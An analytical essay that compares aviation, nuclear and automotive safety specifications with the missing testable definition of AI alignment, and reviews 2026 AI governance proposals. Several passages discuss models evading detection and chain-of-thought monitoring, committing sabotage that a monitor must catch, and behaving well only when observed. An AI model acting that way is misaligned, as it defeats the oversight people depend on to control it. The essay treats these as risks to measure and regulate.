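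In 1919 Edward Warner and Frederick Norton started taking flight measurements at Langley, the laboratory of NASA's predecessor, NACA. Pilots flew a biplane trainer at a series of steady speeds while the engineers recorded how far the stick had moved and how hard the pilot was pushing or pulling. During the 1920s the laboratory built instruments that recorded the controls and the aircraft's motion in flight, so the engineers didn't have to rely on pilots' memories. They could now measure many things, but didn't know which ones pilots cared about.

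By 1935 Warner was advising on a large airliner that several airlines wanted from the manufacturer Douglas. After talking to pilots and engineers, he wrote a list of flying qualities for the designers to meet. Douglas built only one aircraft of that design, but the list gave NACA something to test. Its engineers first used a small monoplane to check whether they could measure the qualities Warner had listed. Robert Gilruth then led tests of more than a dozen very different aircraft and compared the measurements with the pilots' opinions.

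Some of Warner's requirements turned out to be unnecessary. If a pilot lets go of the controls, an aircraft may slowly climb and dive, losing speed as it rises and regaining it as it falls. Warner had set limits on this motion because theorists had studied it for decades and engineers knew how to measure it. But the tests showed no connection between the motion and what pilots thought of an aircraft, because it was so slow that they corrected it easily.

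Another important measurement was stick force per g, which is how much harder a pilot has to pull for each extra unit of acceleration, where 1 g is the ordinary pull of gravity. Too much force tires the pilot and prevents sharp turns, while with too little, a careless tug could break the wings. Gilruth's 1943 report, *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, set a maximum of 6 pounds per g for fighters and 50 for transports and heavy bombers. It also required a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest acceleration the structure was designed to bear.

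Anyone with the right instruments could check this. In a steady level turn with the wings banked at 60 degrees, the aircraft and pilot experience 2 g. At about 70.5 degrees they experience 3 g. If a fighter's pilot has to pull with 5 pounds of force in the first turn and 10 in the second, the stick force is 5 pounds per g, which is under the maximum. If the structure can bear 8 g, which is 7 g more than in level flight, the pilot would reach that limit with a pull of 35 pounds, so the fighter passes the other requirement too. At 4 pounds per g it would take only 28 pounds, and the fighter would fail that requirement.

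The army and navy soon put requirements of this kind into their specifications for new aircraft, and engineers still use stick force per g. Aircraft had meanwhile gone from slow wooden biplanes to metal fighters several times faster, but the requirement was based on what pilots can do with their arms and what they find comfortable, which had hardly changed.

The specification therefore came out of the research, although Warner's draft, written partway through, guided the later work. The demand came mainly from airlines, the armed forces and the engineers themselves. No approver was withholding a certificate until someone defined good flying qualities.

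### A testing rule for aircraft software

DO-178B, the 1992 version of the guidance on aircraft software, took the other route. For software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, it required tests to achieve "modified condition/decision coverage", usually shortened to MC/DC. A decision is a point where the program works out whether a logical statement is true or false, and the conditions are the separate parts of that statement. Under the rule, the tests have to:

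- use every way into and out of the program;
- make every condition and every decision come out both true and false;
- show that each condition can change the decision by itself, while the other conditions stay the same.

Take an invented program that decides whether an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it to slow down after landing, may open. The pilot must have pulled a lever (A), and there must be weight on the left wheels (B) or the right wheels (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)", and there are eight possible combinations:

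| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on left | C: weight on right | Reversers may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Tests 2 and 6 differ only in the lever, and the result changes. Tests 2 and 4 do the same for the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the right wheels. So four tests satisfy the rule instead of eight. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations but needs as few as 11 tests. A weaker rule that required only both outcomes would accept tests 1 and 8, but a program that ignored the right wheels would pass both.

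This was a compromise between testing every combination and testing very little, and in 1992 there was little published evidence of how well it worked. The rule then created a market for tools that record which conditions tests have exercised. It also steered research productively, though on a modest question about the rule itself. John Chilenski of Boeing, who had explained the method in a 1994 paper with Steven Miller, later studied a looser version for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which lets other conditions change as long as they don't affect the result. Tests 3 and 6 would then be enough to show the effect of the lever, since there is weight on one side in both. The difference matters when the same condition appears twice in a decision, because the strict version can then be impossible to satisfy. Certification authorities accepted the looser version in 2001, and the next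 revision of DO-178 allowed it.

In 2000, Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, examined whether the rule was worth the effort. They tested a scientific satellite's attitude control software against its requirements, then added the tests the rule called for. The added tests found important errors that the first set had missed. Achieving the required coverage took about 40% of the total testing time.

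Later studies found ways to satisfy the rule without getting much benefit from it. Ajitha Rajan, Michael Whalen and Mats Heimdahl showed in 2008 that which tests satisfy the rule depends on how the programmer structures the code. In the thrust reverser program, the programmer could first work out "B or C" and store the answer, then combine it with A. The rule then applies to two simple decisions. Tests 2, 4 and 7 satisfy it for both, but the reversers never open in those tests with weight on the right wheels alone. Whalen, Heimdahl, Gregory Gay and Matt Staats reported in 2015 that tests generated automatically to satisfy coverage rules often found fewer faults than the same number of random tests. Coverage did better as a supplement to other testing.

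The four original tests (2, 3, 4 and 6) also wouldn't catch a programmer writing "either side, but not both" instead of "either side". Only test 1, an ordinary landing with weight on both sets of wheels, reveals that mistake. Engineers working to DO-178 would probably include test 1 anyway, because they are supposed to write their tests from the software's requirements and then use coverage to find what the tests missed. Coverage also can't reveal that the requirements are wrong or incomplete. None of these studies measured how many accidents the rule has prevented.

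Even so, a software company in 1992 knew exactly what it had to show. An approver could count the conditions, and researchers could debate whether that count was the right measure.

### What AI companies have written down

No comparable statement exists for an aligned AI model. What the companies have mostly written are capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities that would require stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found such thresholds in nine. Nearly all of them cover help with biological weapons, and the wording at that time shows how much they left to the tester:

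| Company | Threshold for biological and similar weapons | What a tester must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain weapons and use them | How much help is significant |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | How much help is meaningful |
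| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How to estimate the added harm |
| Microsoft | The model gives someone with a science education a meaningful boost in making a known weapon | How large a boost is meaningful |

OpenAI's wording is closer to a testable standard than it looks, since a researcher could compare novices given the model with novices given the tools available in 2021. The difficulty is deciding how large a difference between the groups counts as crossing the threshold. Microsoft argued that qualitative thresholds allow flexibility while understanding is still developing. METR noted that xAI and Magic, unlike most companies, relied heavily on benchmark scores.

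These thresholds help a company decide when it needs protection, but they don't describe what an aligned model would do. The closest thing to such a description is the section on loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with European and Californian law. The section has three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. In the second tier, a model can reliably avoid detection by a variety of tests, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In the third, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control.

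The third tier is almost untestable, because a model that belongs there would defeat the tests that would put it there. The tiers also describe a model's capabilities, and two equally capable models might behave very differently. OpenAI treats its tests as proxies and decides whether a model has reached a tier by making "a holistic judgment" on all the evidence. An approver could disagree with that judgment, but would have nothing like a stick force measurement to show that it was wrong.

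In practice OpenAI has also used a relative standard, as when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra for doing worse than its predecessor. Two people can check whether a model is worse than the last one without defining perfect alignment. But this standard allows the last model's flaws to persist, and it gives no guidance when a new model can do harmful things that the old one couldn't.

### Laws that wait for a standard

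European law requires companies to have thresholds but leaves them to write the content. Developers can choose to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. As METR quotes the code, a developer who signs must define "measurable" risk tiers in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds.

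A company could satisfy both by choosing thresholds that are convenient to measure. Mowshowitz raised a similar worry about mandatory risk reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubting that anyone could specify one that xAI, Meta or even Anthropic would find hard to game. He complained that Anthropic already had one framework for Californian law and another that it took seriously. OpenAI also has two frameworks, but it presents the legal one as a baseline and says its own can go further.

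The rest of the AI Act shows what happens when a law depends on a specification that doesn't exist yet. The Act treats some uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, as high-risk and requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness for them. European standards bodies were supposed to turn such words into something a company could test. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties and gave the missing standards as a main reason. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change became law on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of them would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026.

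Slow standards work caused fewer problems in aviation. The revision that replaced DO-178B took about seven years to write, but DO-178B stayed in use in the meantime. High-risk AI had no previous standard, so the duties themselves had to be delayed. The European standards don't cover frontier models, and a standard for hiring software is much easier to write than a definition of alignment. Committees have several more months to finish the hiring software standard, but nobody could promise that a committee would define alignment by any date.

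### The November 2026 proposals

OpenAI came closest to proposing a shared specification for frontier AI in two posts in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, dated 22 November, Pachocki said he wanted an industry standard with a first limit on development, measured by something people can track at every company, and a clear statement of what companies must achieve before going past it. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human abilities.

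Both posts favour perplexity as the main measure, alongside others. A language model reads text in small pieces and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, so a better predictor scores lower. Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. He wrote that a model at about 0.76 started producing "groundbreaking results" in mathematics, and he expected further surprises at around 0.68 to 0.7. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the actual next piece a probability of about 37%. That rises to about 47% at 0.76 and about 50% at 0.69.

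The figure of 0.68 to 0.7 is a forecast, and Pachocki didn't propose it as the limit. Most of a specification is still missing:

| Part of the specification | What OpenAI proposed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Perplexity, with other evaluations | Which other evaluations, and how to compare companies |
| First limit | There should be one | The number, and when it would apply |
| Condition for going further | Better monitoring of AI behaviour, for example a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring | The test and the pass mark |
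| Enforcement | Shared standards between companies | Who checks, and what happens to a company that breaks the limit |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* pointed out that Pachocki hadn't given the first limit or a date for it. Reuters made the same point about the milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). After the second post, Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that the proposal still had no first limit, verifier or penalty. Altman called it a "high-level idea" and wrote that the details would matter a lot, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

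At least one other company has been able to use the measure. Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran one of its own base models on OpenAI's test text and reported 0.819. The comparison was fair because both companies split text into pieces in the same way. Most companies don't share a method, so Microsoft's AI chief suggested that they may have to report prediction error per byte of text instead. They would also need a different test text, since OpenAI's figures come from its internal program code.

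It is less clear that perplexity tracks danger. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observed from OpenAI's graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. An industry-wide limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped very little of that progress. Mowshowitz still wanted every company to publish its perplexity scores, because a steep improvement within one family of models is informative even if nobody can compare scores across families.

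Engineers could measure an aircraft's slow climb and dive well, but it didn't predict what people cared about. Perplexity may have a similar problem, though Pachocki's evidence suggests it isn't quite as bad, since very large improvements in perplexity have come with new abilities. But he admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and a limit has to be set in advance.

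Amodei's proposals leave similar gaps. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists his five principles for legislation, one of which is that companies must meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. He wants the law to impose this, whereas OpenAI relies on agreement between companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework did include exact numbers, but they determine which companies the rules apply to and don't help anyone decide whether a model is safe. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would cover developers who use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expects to replace the computing threshold with one based on capability.

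### Whether the search for a specification is the research

A supporter of safety cases could accept all of this and still argue that the missing definition of alignment is the best reason to start demanding evidence, because trying to write down what the evidence must show is the most useful research available. Warner had no specification either. He wrote a draft, other people tested it, and the finished requirements were the research result.

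Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, made a version of this argument about the companies' own policies. He thought research alone could easily take decades to reach a mature understanding of AI risks, so companies should publish vague, poorly justified commitments early and keep improving them, as they would the first version of a product. He suggested that critics worry less about rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they listed as open.

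The history of flying qualities supports him up to a point. Warner's list was useful even though parts of it were wrong, and Gilruth's would have taken longer without it. But NACA could find the wrong parts by comparing its measurements with pilots' opinions. A pilot who had just landed could say whether the aircraft was easy to fly, and pilots mostly agreed after enough practice. An aircraft with bad controls was dangerous, but test pilots usually brought it back. Alignment researchers don't have a judge like that. Users would give the same verdict on a model that behaves well because it is aligned and one that behaves well because it has detected that it is being observed.

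UK AISI's proposed blind tests are a partial substitute, because whoever trained the bad goal into the model knows the right answer, and researchers can find out which measurements reveal it. This is how a draft requirement for monitoring might begin:

```
Draft 1: People must be able to monitor the model.

Draft 2: A monitor that reads the model's reasoning must notice
         when the model tries to sabotage its task.

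Draft 3: On 500 tasks, in 100 of which testers have trained or told
         the model to commit sabotage, the monitor must catch at least
         95 attempts and raise no more than 4 false alarms.
```

The third draft is testable, though its numbers are invented. Researchers could improve it as Gilruth's team improved Warner's list. For example, they might find that the monitor's success depends on the length of the task, or that the monitor does much worse when the model has learned the bad goal than when testers have told it to misbehave. Each finding would at least give researchers a reason to test later models in the same way. The most serious doubt would still be whether a model that developed its own bad goal would behave like one that testers had given a bad goal.

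This is a good argument for drafting specifications now, but a weaker one for expecting an approver's demand to cause the research, because NACA did its work with no approver waiting. The argument also depends on why people change the drafts. NACA dropped the limits on slow climbing and diving because tests showed that they didn't matter. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause because its competitors hadn't made the same commitment, which may be a good reason but isn't a discovery about safety. If companies revise their thresholds mostly for reasons like that, frequent revision won't bring them closer to a specification.

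A company would also have to choose the figure of 95 in the third draft. If it sets that figure for its own model, the easiest choice to defend is a figure the model already achieves.

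## Whether the approver can judge the answer

An approver with its own engineers would not have to accept the figure of 95. The engineers could ask whether the five missed attempts had anything in common, or whether the model could tell it was in a test. The company's staff could ask the same questions, but they have less reason to, because a bad answer might delay a release.

Technical staff can also reject evidence that would convince an outsider, as HSE's assessors did when offshore operators applied a formula to walls it didn't fit. Staff who stay in the job remember what they learned, so the next applicant faces the questions that the last one struggled with and can find out which arguments the approver accepted. Research results can pass from one design to the next this way. Britain's nuclear inspectors did all of this for the Sizewell B reactor, though at a cost that experts later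 criticised.

### A computer that shuts down a reactor

Sizewell B was Britain's first pressurised water reactor. Like any reactor, it needs a protection system that detects when a measurement such as temperature passes a limit, then drops the control rods and starts the emergency pumps. Older British plants used hard-wired circuits for this. Nuclear Electric, the state-owned company building the plant, wanted to use computers for the primary protection system and keep a separate hard-wired system as a backup.

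The computers ran in four parallel sets, so one broken component wouldn't matter. But all four ran the same software, so a programming mistake in one would be in all of them. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official study group, explain why testing is less reassuring for software than for most machinery. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles the number ten correctly may still fail on nine. They thought that even surprisingly small programs must be assumed to contain mistakes.

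The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, part of HSE, could stop the plant from starting. A minister told Parliament that the inspectors would not let Nuclear Electric load fuel until they had approved the safety case for the whole protection system (Hansard, 1990). A later parliamentary answer says the inspectors had published what they wanted to see (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The table lists their main demands, as Littlewood and colleagues describe them, with the doubt each one addresses.

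| What the inspectors wanted | The doubt behind it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the company had followed the international standard for nuclear software and a quality plan | Careless work may leave mistakes that nobody finds later |
| A link from every feature of the design back to a written requirement | The program may do something that nobody asked for |
| A separate team to examine the finished software, partly with code-analysis tools | The developers may miss their own mistakes |
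| Tests that imitate many different emergencies | The program may fail in a situation that nobody thought of |
| Controls on every later change | A small correction may break something else |

According to Hansard (1992), the inspectors had spent several years meeting regulators from the United States, Canada and France who had assessed similar systems, so they could draw on experience abroad. Canada's experience was a warning against raising questions late. Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, says that Canada's regulators questioned the software for the Darlington plant when the work was already well advanced. The company then had to restate the requirements in formal logic, analyse the code, and show about 10,000 successful shutdowns in simulated emergencies. This took great effort, but it gave the designer, operator and regulator an agreed set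 of standards, which engineers then applied to reactors of the same family in South Korea.

At Sizewell B, the buyer's independent checks took roughly as much effort as developing the system. Part of this work was static analysis, which uses tools to examine a program's possible behavior without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes that analysis for other engineers. The inspectors also wanted proof that the code inside the machines matched the code people had read. Welbourne, whose former employer helped to prepare the safety demonstration, cites 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines, or 400 lines per person per year.

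The effort did find problems. Littlewood and colleagues say that data from Sizewell and from software experiments show that expert reading can be very effective at finding faults. They add that some kinds of fault are very hard to find by reading, and that different review methods seem to catch different kinds. This supports the inspectors' decision to ask for several kinds of evidence.

Some outsiders still weren't satisfied. The British Computer Society, the professional body for computing, published an open letter about the system. Hansard (1993) records the inspectors' view that the letter raised no safety issue new to them.

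### The claim the inspectors accepted

A protection system rarely has to act, so engineers measure its reliability as the probability p that it fails when needed. The system will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below some limit, engineers need enough tests that a system with p at that limit would have less than a 1% chance of passing them all. The number of tests needed is about 4.6 divided by the limit.

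| Claimed chance of failure | Tests without a failure | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | more than 4 years |

Littlewood and colleagues give the first two test counts, and tests of the Sizewell software averaged five minutes each. The simulator also has to produce each kind of emergency about as often as it would really occur, and someone has to judge every result correctly.

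In 1991 the inspectors had concluded that they could accept a claim slightly better than 1 in 10,000 for a computer system that met all their requirements. They didn't think anyone could demonstrate 1 in 100,000 with the techniques of the time. The safety case for Sizewell B needed only 1 in 1,000 from the computers, with 1 in 10,000 from the hard-wired backup.

Welbourne's general arithmetic shows why such modest figures can be enough. Some faults that need a shutdown may occur up to ten times a year, and regulators typically want fewer than one radioactive release in a million years. Protection can therefore fail no more than about once in ten million demands. A system that fails once in 1,000 demands and a backup that fails once in 10,000 would together reach that figure if they never failed for the same reason. This is hard to prove for two computer systems, because programmers working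 separately may make similar mistakes. It is more believable when the backup is a simple circuit with no software.

Nuclear Electric didn't need a breakthrough in software reliability, because a simple backup provided part of the protection. An AI company that has a person approve every outgoing request would be doing something similar.

Littlewood and colleagues thought that Sizewell B had been very expensive for the "rather modest integrity" that the inspectors eventually accepted. But the method remained in use after the project. When the inspectors assessed the UK EPR, a later reactor design, the designers had to lower the reliability they claimed for its computers, according to HSE. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from the old inspectorate, records that the designers also had to justify the new figures before HSE would agree to safety-related construction. Modern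 Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* (2020) reports that Atkins, an engineering firm, would use MALPAS, one of the code-analysis tools from the Sizewell work, on two reactors of that design. In March 2024, ONR inspectors visited Germany while engineers were testing the new protection system there (ONR, 2024).

This steered research productively for more than thirty years, although much of what lasted was a way of checking and a limit on what to claim. Under current guidance, British inspectors should assume that a complex system may fail about once in ten demands unless the operator gives a robust reason to expect better.

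### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 1998 study group wanted Britain to review its costly system of independent checks and learn from other industries. One example was American aviation, where some of a manufacturer's own engineers check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. The group also noted that assessing software is highly subjective, which may make it harder for an assessor to resist pressure.

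In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. Two of the aircraft crashed soon after take-off, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's input.

The FAA then invited nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to help it examine how it had approved the flight controls. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). By then the FAA was delegating much of its checking to a unit inside Boeing, called an organization designation authorization. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the reviewers found signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees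 who did this work.

They also found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project and that those specialists knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). According to AIN's summary, the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's proposals for certifying MCAS because it knew too little about what the software did and was barely involved in overseeing it. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that Boeing had also withheld key information from regulators.

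The reviewers point out that the FAA's certification process had helped to produce an exemplary safety record, with one airline passenger killed in the United States in more than ten years. But FAA staff judged MCAS from an old description of the software. Boeing had designed MCAS as a fairly mild function for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. The reviewers asked whether poor communication was part of the reason nobody addressed the consequences.

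The similarity between the old and new aircraft also made it easier to miss the problem. Under American rules, a manufacturer that changes an approved design mainly has to show that the changed parts, and whatever they affect, meet the requirements. The reviewers concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects or for how pilots would respond. Research stays useful for longer when designs are stable, but that stability can also give an approver a reason not to ask new questions.

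The review is limited as evidence because the team had about four months, looked at only part of the certification, and didn't have to agree on its recommendations. It also took no position on whether delegation was a good idea. Still, the certification it describes differs from Sizewell B in a way that matters for AI. At Sizewell B, everyone knew that the reactor's computers were the new and difficult part, so the inspectors put their effort there. An AI company knows which parts of its training it has changed since the last model, but an approver may know only about the changes the company chooses to mention.

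### Cars, which nobody approves before sale

Since the 1960s, federal law has required American car makers to certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, but they don't need an approver's consent. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall. Its standards cover brakes and crash protection in detail but include almost nothing about how to write software.

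The car industry wrote those rules itself. Littlewood and colleagues list guidelines for vehicle software that a British industry group published in 1994. Welbourne describes a general standard for safety-critical electronics, then still a draft, whose writers expected each industry to produce its own version. The car industry's version, ISO 26262, first appeared in 2011.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each dangerous malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and how hard it would be for a driver to avoid the harm. The ratings set a level from A to D. Software that could slam on the brakes at motorway speed would probably get a D, while a failed rear light would rate much lower. For software at level D, the standard strongly recommends MC/DC, the coverage rule from aviation. It also calls for a safety case. Someone outside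 the department that built the system has to assess it, but may work for the same company.

An industry can adopt demanding methods even if no one has the power to refuse its products. Car makers buy many of their electronics from suppliers, and large car makers have engineers who can write the standard into a contract and check the work. A company that ignored its industry's standard would also have trouble defending itself in court after an accident.

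Customers and lawsuits only partly replace government here. European companies did much of the work on ISO 26262, and European countries approve new types of car before sale. NHTSA can also force a manufacturer to fix cars already on the road.

Lawsuits also have a poor record of settling technical questions early. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury blamed a Toyota's electronics for a fatal 2007 crash, after an expert witness described faults he had found in the source code. In 2011, NASA engineers helping NHTSA at its request had reported finding no electronic fault that would explain such accidents. Whichever view was right, nobody tested the question in public until well after people were hurt.

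An AI company's business customers could make similar demands about security or accuracy, where they can check the answer. Few of them could check whether a model behaves well only when somebody is watching, and the worst outcomes would mostly hurt people who never signed a contract. Liability is also a weak deterrent if the damage exceeds everything the company owns. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Mowshowitz doubted that even a billion-dollar fine for breaking AI safety laws would be enough by itself.

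### June 2026

For a few weeks in 2026, the American government seems to have acted as an approver of frontier AI without a test to apply. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a testing programme for frontier models. The programme was officially voluntary, and the testing was classified.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who worked on the administration's AI strategy, gives the fullest account of what followed. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he says he argued when Trump signed the order that it would work as compulsory licensing in practice. The administration then withdrew public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, over security fears. Soon afterwards it apparently asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of American companies.

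Ball says that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission, including the officials refusing it. He expected them to keep refusing until they had a standard that made them feel a model was safe. This is easy to believe, because officials will get the blame for approving a dangerous model, while nobody can prove that a refusal was unnecessary. According to some reports, the government was writing a standard, but Ball didn't know whether it would publish one. He also thought a standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

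He blames much of this on a lack of expertise. He knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, had recently hired a head who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. CAISI's other staff were reportedly ordered to stop work for much of the crisis and could not talk to other agencies.

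Ball has ties to OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in getting its model released, though he says the essay doesn't represent its views. He himself qualifies some of the most striking details, including the limits on GPT-5.6 and the order to stop work. His criticism doesn't simply follow the industry's interest, since he thinks the government's fears were legitimate and blames people who spent a year dismissing them. Others have raised some of his wider concerns. Mowshowitz, writing just after Trump signed the order, strongly agreed with OpenAI that CAISI should be responsible for testing, not the National Security Agency. Later in the year, some people planning an industry standards body doubted that CAISI had enough resources. Neither source confirms what the government told Anthropic and OpenAI, so the central story rests on Ball's account.

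If his account is right, the episode had almost no chance of steering research. Nuclear Electric could read what the inspectors wanted and spend years producing it, whereas Anthropic could not know whether to hire more security engineers, run different tests, or wait for officials to change their minds. Ball points out that companies earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, so every week of uncertainty was expensive. A company in that position has a strong reason to lobby and little reason to start a research project.

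The refusals also ended sooner than Ball's reasoning implied. By September OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released another version of Fable in November.

### Who could judge a frontier model

Just after Trump signed the order, and before the restrictions, OpenAI had published its own plan for federal oversight. As Mowshowitz describes it, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend safety measures, but could not approve or block a release. Its staff could still ask difficult questions and remember the answers. Ball liked the plan because he thought a civilian agency doing mostly unclassified tests was less likely to become a licensing office.

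OpenAI's plan drew on state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and its list of common elements included independent assessment and auditing. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but if those promises come from the company's own safety framework, the company has also chosen what the auditor checks. The 737 MAX reviewers similarly warned that complying with every rule doesn't make a complex aircraft safe. Mowshowitz thought the state laws were already weak, and he worried that Congress would weaken them further and then stop the states from doing more.

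The main public bodies differ in what they can do:

| Body | What it can do | What it can't do, or lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Test models that companies agree to share, and fund safety research | It has no legal power to refuse a release |
| CAISI | Test American companies' models | OpenAI's plan would not let it block a release, and some in the industry doubt it has enough resources |
| EU AI Office | Demand information, evaluate a model itself, and support action to restrict or withdraw it | Companies don't need its approval before release |

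The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which the Office is part of, can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. This approach is closer to NHTSA's regulation of cars than to the nuclear inspectors' work on Sizewell B, since the regulator mostly acts on products already in use. A car recall can work because a fault usually harms a few people at a time and the car stays with its owner. Withdrawing a model would do much less good if someone had already stolen it.

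UK AISI may be best placed to ask good questions, because its teams have spent years working out what a safety case for a frontier model would need. But it doesn't decide whether companies can release their models, and some of the people who did that work, including Irving and Pfau, have left. Their knowledge may still reach the field through published research, but they won't be at the institute when the next company gives it a model.

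None of these bodies combines the power of the nuclear inspectors with staff who have already judged several similar cases. The safety thresholds that Amodei proposed on 30 November would therefore need both a law and somebody who could tell whether a company had met them.

### The companies' own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He thought industry should provide most of the funding, because the organisation would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI said in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

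Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that they had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order didn't win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese article on the same reporting, says the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

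The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or how it would share that work with CAISI.

It could probably afford better staff than a government office. 李's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who runs METR and described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, and Paul Christiano, who co-proposed debate in 2018 and now advises CAISI. Both could recognise a weak argument about alignment. 李 says the planners hadn't yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he might have to judge a company he is connected to.

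The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers. But a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. Most brokerage firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The AI companies plan no government oversight of their body, and Stan reports that they haven't said what enforcement powers it would have.

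It might be better suited to writing standards than to approving. ISO 26262 shows that competing companies can agree on demanding methods, and a shared standard for testing whether monitors catch sabotage would fill part of the gap in written specifications. Standards bodies can also protect the companies that write the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, warned that companies and politicians sometimes create a new organisation mainly to appear to be responding to a risk.

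李 reports that the new body's first round of assessments would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. A company that accepted a refusal from the body could therefore lose customers to a competitor that had never applied.

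## Whether experience of use can supply the evidence

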